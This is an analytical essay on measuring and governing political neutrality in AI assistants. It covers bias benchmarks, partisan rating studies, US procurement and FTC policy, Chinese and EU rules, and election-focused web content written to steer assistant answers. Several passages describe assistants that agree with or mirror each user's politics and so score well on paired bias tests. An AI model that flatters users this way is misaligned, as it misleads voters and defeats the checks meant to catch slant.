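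Anthropic's newer models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, the company gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find where the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run had been published. It tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a grader from another company judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. With only 36 pairs, a result of 34 is consistent with a true rate of about 82% to 98%.

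An assistant that enthusiastically agrees with every user could do well on the paired test, because its answers to both sides would be equally detailed and helpful. The measure of opposing views and OpenAI's check for amplifying the user's view would detect some of this. The requirement of similar evidence can also penalize an honest assistant, which should not make both cases look equally well supported when the research strongly favours one.

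### How users of both parties rate the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant by asking the public to judge it. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The raters compared answers in pairs without knowing which models wrote them. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. They rated one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

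Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that people rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Republicans and Democrats agreed, which makes these ratings fairly convincing. Republicans might see a left-wing slant in any answer they dislike, but Democrats have less reason to.

People can still rate an accurate answer as biased. If the evidence on some question favours the Democrats, an honest answer may look slanted to everyone. Westwood and his colleagues caution that perceived slant is only one standard among several. Such misjudgments are less of a problem for the topics they studied, which mostly involved trade-offs between values. When they told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people rated them as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested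 in using the models. But the same instruction could make a model's answers about vaccines worse.

The *Washington Post* ran a newer, similar test. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT used only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Grok, which its maker markets as an alternative to left-leaning rivals, also used left-leaning arguments more often on average. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) notes that every chatbot the newspaper tested leaned left.

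These findings seem to contradict the low bias scores that OpenAI gives its models and the 89% that Anthropic gave GPT-5. The models and dates differ, and the tests measure different things. Anthropic tested whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask for help. The *Post* and Westwood's team tested what a model says when the question doesn't take a side. A model could write equally good essays for and against a rent cap, but still give only the arguments in favor when Dana asks whether the cap is a good idea. The second kind of test is more relevant to an undecided voter.

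### Comparing an assistant's influence with deliberation

All these measures assess what an assistant writes, whereas DeliberationBench measures how reading it changes people's opinions. As Stray argued, a change of opinion isn't harmful in itself, so the test needs a standard for good changes. Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls as the standard because people who disagree about a policy may still accept balanced study and discussion as a fair way to form an opinion about it.

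By this standard, the chats did fairly well, since they tended to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation. People who had chatted about travel showed no such pattern, so the result came from discussing the policies. But opinions became more spread out after the chats and less spread out after deliberation. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same after the chats but shrank after deliberation by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

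An assistant can change opinions in the same pattern as deliberation and still push people to one side. Suppose deliberation changes average support for four left-wing proposals by +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1. An assistant that adds a half-point push to the left on each would produce changes of +1.5, +1, 0 and −0.5. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, so researchers also need to compare their sizes.

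The standard has other limits, most of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. The polls depend on someone's choice of experts and reading material. The participants were all American, and half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots themselves. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. An assistant might also inform people better than a deliberative poll, in which case a mismatch would count in its favour. The researchers therefore advise companies not to train models to match the polls.

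### Three systems that average 5

Even a good measure can mislead if researchers reduce it to one average. Suppose they ask three systems whether abortion should be legal, and score the answers from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Half of the users are liberals and half are conservatives. One system always refuses, and the researchers count each refusal as a 5. Another gives everyone a middle answer, and the third mirrors each user's views. All three could average about 5, even though they behave differently.

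| System | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives | Average | Gap | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 5 (assigned) | 5 (assigned) | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Gives everyone the same answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Mirrors its users | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 100% |

The systems have the same average but behave very differently. The refusing system takes no position, while the system that gives the middle answer takes one that many people on both sides oppose, perhaps that abortion should be legal only in early pregnancy. The mirroring system tells each group roughly what it wants to hear, so its average depends on who uses it. If 60% of its users were liberals, the average would rise to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, and the system would seem to lean left although its policy hadn't changed.

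Reporting refusals separately and giving an average for each group would distinguish these three systems. In Timoneda's audit, counting refusals as 5 hid most of the change between two versions of Grok. Researchers should also report how much the answers vary within each group, because a system that answered 0 or 10 at random would average 5 with both groups while giving every user an extreme answer.

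### How much neutrality is attainable

An assistant can easily avoid taking a position, but a bare refusal is a poor answer, and silence also conveys something. It can also take a middle position, but it seldom has a good reason to. It cannot have an equal effect on both sides whenever the evidence favours one, unless it hides some of that evidence.

Equal treatment of users is the easiest kind of neutrality to achieve. Anyone can test it by asking the same question as a liberal and as a conservative. The answers should be nearly identical unless a user has asked for advice based on her own aims, and some systems already come close to this on some subjects. Treating the two sides' arguments equally is harder, because it requires judging which claims the evidence supports. Approval from both sides is a useful check on that judgement, as long as accuracy comes first. A company can reasonably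 promise both kinds of equal treatment within a stated margin, but it can't promise that everyone will find the result neutral.

An assistant could score almost perfectly on today's tests and still be slanted on a local ballot measure such as Measure K. The American bias tests mostly cover national disputes such as immigration and taxes. They largely omit local questions, where voters have the fewest other cues and an assistant's slant could matter most. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, than in prominent ones.

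## Who decides what counts as neutral

Before a company can promise to treat both sides of a question equally, someone has to decide which questions have two sides. A company trying to be fair could have its assistant present the effect of rent caps on construction as either fact or disputed, and that choice might well change Dana's vote on Measure K.

Users can partly decide what counts as neutral, for instance by asking for the best case against a finding. But most people ask a plain question and accept the answer they get, so someone else has to choose the default. That could be the company, a government or an independent body.

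### Companies choose by default

At present, the companies mostly decide what counts as neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their assistants should behave, along with scores from their own bias tests. The public can learn from these what a company intends. Outsiders can test how an assistant behaves by sending it thousands of questions, as Timoneda and others have, but they can't inspect the training material, the instructions to the people who rated its answers, or the filters in the ordinary app.

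A company can also change how an assistant handles politics without announcing it. Grok largely stopped accommodating liberals on abortion between two versions, and only xAI knows whether the change was intentional. Such changes become harder to check once a company retires the old version. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) used data on election answers that other researchers had collected in February 2026, partly from Grok models. By the time Zhang and Xiao ran their own tests, those models were no longer available, and they had to use a Google model instead.

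AI companies also have a stake in some of the questions they classify. For example, informed people disagree on the political question of whether strict AI rules slow innovation, and a company that builds AI has a reason to treat one answer as settled.

### The American government as a customer

The United States government has tried to influence the default through what it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and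 inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A vendor can meet that last condition by disclosing its standing instructions, specifications or test results. The order therefore partly matches the fourth view, since it allows a leaning that the vendor discloses. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

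The order does not list settled questions or give a procedure for identifying them, but it does settle one dispute by including unconscious bias and systemic racism in its definition of DEI. Researchers study and argue about both ideas, so an assistant that explained the evidence for them might seem truthful under the first principle and ideological under the second. Other complaints in the order are easier for people in both parties to accept, such as the one about an image generator that made a plain factual error by changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

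Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, explained how to apply the order in December 2025. News reports described his guidance as a mandate for vendors to measure political bias, but the text is weaker than that. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
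- a summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

An agency that thinks it needs more assurance may request a second tier of information, which includes bias test results, standing instructions, content filters and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign rules. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

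Agencies have since applied the principles differently. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is much more demanding than Vought's minimum. The assistant's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for bias with methods such as paired prompts, fix any systematic bias at its own expense, give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, and recheck the system every year. The clause doesn't yet cover the contractors that run the department's laboratories.

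In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, wanted contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the two principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the June draft required them simply to "ensure" compliance, but it no longer named DEI as the example of a dogma. Contractors protested, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade coalition's objection that companies reselling or running someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

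The final version, which took effect on 19 October, largely drops the language of neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it no longer bans partisan judgements, and that contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. But the government may test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. The Pentagon issued its own templates a day later. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory, although each part of the department can adapt the wording.

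### Can the government buy neutrality?

The First Amendment prevents the government from banning speech because of its viewpoint, but MLex observes that the government may send a message through its spending. Defenders of the order can argue that an agency buying a chatbot is a customer choosing a tool. Civil servants will use the tool to answer letters and summarize evidence for people of every party, so the government has good reason to refuse a partisan one. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and companies can still sell other customers whatever they like.

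Critics reply that a condition on federal sales will also affect AI used outside the government. In a letter to AI companies, Senator Ed Markey argued that the order gives firms with large government contracts a strong financial reason to avoid speech that would upset the administration. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) similarly argues that companies would have to conform to the administration's own ideology. Trump's remarks at the signing did little to ease these concerns. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he complained of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and urged all American companies to reject it.

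A 2013 Supreme Court decision suggests what the legal dispute might depend on. Congress had required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they took federal money to fight HIV abroad. The court struck down the condition because it governed what the groups said outside the work the money paid for.

By that reasoning, much depends on whether a company can sell the government a neutral version without changing its public assistant. The government's case is strong if separate standing instructions are enough, but if the company has to retrain the underlying model, Dana gets the government's version too. The order's text supports both possibilities, since it lets companies comply through disclosure but also requires models "developed in accordance with" the principles.

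Vague terms strengthen the objection, because a company that doesn't know what officials will count as a dogma has reason to avoid anything they might dislike. The GSA's October clause removes some of the vague language, but the government's right to test for any factor and suspend use at any time still leaves companies unsure what officials will accept. A later administration could use the same powers against a different set of ideas.

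In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that went beyond purchasing. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives". This could include companies that train a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC argued, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, that consumers expect truthful answers, so a company that steers answers towards some other objective without adequate disclaimers probably deceives its customers. The FTC also argued that federal rules override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI law.

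The digital-rights group EFF (2026) asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the commission would judge which AI answers are accurate enough, that it would exceed its legal powers, and that vague rules would let officials pressure companies informally. The Supreme Court gave critics some support in a 2024 case about social media, writing that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

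The FTC's argument is most convincing when a company advertises an objective assistant and secretly slants it. The commission would then hold the company to its own promise, as it might with any false advertisement. The argument is much less convincing if officials have to decide whether an answer about unconscious bias or rent control is true.

### China and the European Union

When Trump signed the order, the Associated Press compared it to China's use of state power to make AI fit the ruling party's values (*Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, carried by WCCB Charlotte). The comparison is partly fair because both governments name ideas they want models to avoid. But the American order covers what the government buys, while China regulates every generative AI service offered to its public.

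Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers whose services could shape public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

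A technical standard from February 2024 turned these duties into a test. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Because the second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, a Chinese assistant has to answer many political questions, and answer them acceptably, to meet the standard. It can't treat Taiwan's status as open for discussion, though most people elsewhere would call it contested.

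European Union law doesn't prescribe a political position. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to democratic processes, according to the act's preamble. Any system intended to influence how people vote also counts as high-risk under the act. A general assistant probably doesn't count, because its maker doesn't intend it for that purpose, but a chatbot built to recommend parties might.

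Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their effects on elections, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large platforms or search engines. An assistant has these duties only if the Commission designates it as one.

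Under the European approach, companies decide what neutrality means and are asked to look for harm. This avoids an official list of correct opinions, but a regulator still has to judge when influence becomes a risk to democracy. A government that disliked an assistant's answers could try to use that judgement against the assistant.

Rules in one country can also affect users elsewhere. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its decisions about online content. In the study, Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticizing Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Those refusals might come from caution about local law or from patterns in the training text, and testing Claude's answers can't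 easily distinguish the two. Vought's second tier would help, because it lets an agency ask what a company changed to comply with foreign rules.

### People who write for the assistants

Outsiders could influence the answers even if everyone agreed on who should set the default. Many assistants search the web before replying, and a campaign can publish pages designed for them to find and use. This practice is called generative engine optimization, and Zhang and Xiao tested how it might affect an election.

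They first examined the sources that four AI systems cited when people asked which party to support in Japan's lower-house election of February 2026. News outlets supplied 46% to 61% of the citations. Another 25% to 44% came from parties, candidates and others publishing on their own sites, and in one system as much as 22% came from open platforms such as Reddit. Independent institutions, including government agencies, supplied no more than 3%. So a large share of the citations came from places where people with a stake in the election can publish cheaply.

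Zhang and Xiao then took pages about the Japanese election and the 2024 American presidential race, had a model rewrite one page in each set to favour a chosen party, and compared the answers before and after. Rewrites seldom made a party more visible unless they were meant to help it, and those that were often had a small effect. One of the more effective kinds raised the share of answers mentioning a leading Japanese party from about 72% to 77%, and the share mentioning a minor party from about 29% to 33%. The minor party gained more proportionally, so small parties and little-known candidates may have most to gain from such rewrites.

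Information about the user could affect an answer more than rewriting a single page, which added about two percentage points. In the American tests, one model's answers to self-described Democrats and Republicans differed by 11.6 points in the share of party-related text that was about Democrats. The difference was about three points in the other two models.

These figures measure visibility, not persuasion, and count a hostile mention the same as a friendly one. Zhang and Xiao also gave the models a fixed set of pages, so they didn't test whether a live search would have found the rewritten one. But they changed only one page at a time, and a campaign could publish hundreds. A campaign on Measure K might have only a handful of pages to compete with.

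### A few assistants and many newspapers

Newspapers have always made choices like these without a public body approving them. One reason to worry more about assistants is that a few of them serve most users, so a single mistake can reach more people. Suppose ten newspapers have equal numbers of readers, and each has a 10% chance of misreporting what Measure K would do. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half of the readers get a wrong account is about 1 in 7,000. If everyone uses one assistant with the same 10% error rate, that chance is 1 in 10. The average voter is equally likely to be misinformed in both cases, but errors are far more likely to decide the vote when everyone uses the same assistant.

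Real newspapers copy one another, so their errors are not independent. The errors of rival assistants may not be independent either, because the assistants learn from much of the same text and can find the same campaign pages.

An assistant's answers are also private, so if it misdescribes Measure K to Dana, neither campaign knows that there is anything to correct.

However, parties, campaigns and newspapers still compete for voters' attention, and most people hear about an election from several of them. Critics can also weaken an assistant's influence directly, as the warnings of partisan bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Although individual answers are private, a campaign can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times and publish the results.

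This competition works best in prominent contests, where both parties have staff watching for errors. In a city referendum or a judicial race, there may be nobody to notice a mistake and few other sources to contradict it. Warnings also reduce the influence of accurate answers, so competition limits an assistant's power without making its answers more reliable.

### What each remedy would fix

People who distrust both companies and governments as judges of neutrality have several ways to make either more accountable.

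| Remedy | Problem it would reduce | Problem it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies | Nobody knows what the company intends | The assistant may not follow the policy |
| Independent audits | Companies grade their own assistants | Someone has to choose the questions and the standard |
| Notice of changes | A new version may behave differently without warning | Notice doesn't show whether the change was an improvement |
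| Citizen panels | Company staff or officials decide what is contested | A panel can be wrong about facts |
| Access for researchers | Outsiders can't see real conversations or their effects | Companies may choose friendly researchers, and users need privacy |

Published policies are the easiest remedy, and some companies already have them. They are more useful if they make commitments specific enough that one can tell when they have been broken, such as a promise that answers on abortion won't differ by more than a stated amount between liberal and conservative users.

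Audits could check such promises, as long as the auditor doesn't depend on anyone with a stake in the result. Under the Energy Department's clause, the contractor supplies the tests and the government approves them, so both help define bias. The Oversight Board is more independent of Anthropic, but Meta finances it and offers a rival assistant. An auditor with members from opposing parties would be more credible, particularly if it published its questions after each round and wrote new ones for the next, so that companies couldn't train their models on the test.

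Notice of changes to a model matters most close to an election. The Energy Department requires notice in advance. The GSA allows seven days after a change, so a company that changed its model a week before a vote could report it on election day. The GSA also requires notice only for changes that materially increase bias or make the model worse in certain other ways, and the company has to judge whether bias has increased. Both notices go to the government, and users of the public assistant learn nothing from them. A public record of changes would help users more, especially if companies kept old versions available to researchers for a year or so.

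Citizen panels are the remedy that most directly addresses who decides what counts as neutral. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model's political leanings were similar to those of a model trained on Anthropic's own rules, so public involvement doesn't necessarily change an assistant's slant, though it may give people a better reason to accept the rules.

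Panels could also help with local questions, which national audits can't cover. In Oregon, panels of about 20 randomly selected voters have spent several days questioning campaigners and experts about a ballot measure, then written a one-page statement for the official voters' guide. If Dana's city did this, an assistant could give her the panel's findings on Measure K, including any points its members disagreed on. But the process takes time and money, and few cities would repeat it for every measure.

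Giving researchers access would let them learn things that the other remedies can't reveal. Audits with invented users can show that an assistant can mirror people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use or whether this changes their votes. With users' consent, a company could let independent researchers randomly vary how its assistant answers questions about ballot measures and survey those users after the election. The company would have to commit in advance to letting the researchers publish the results, including any that embarrassed it.
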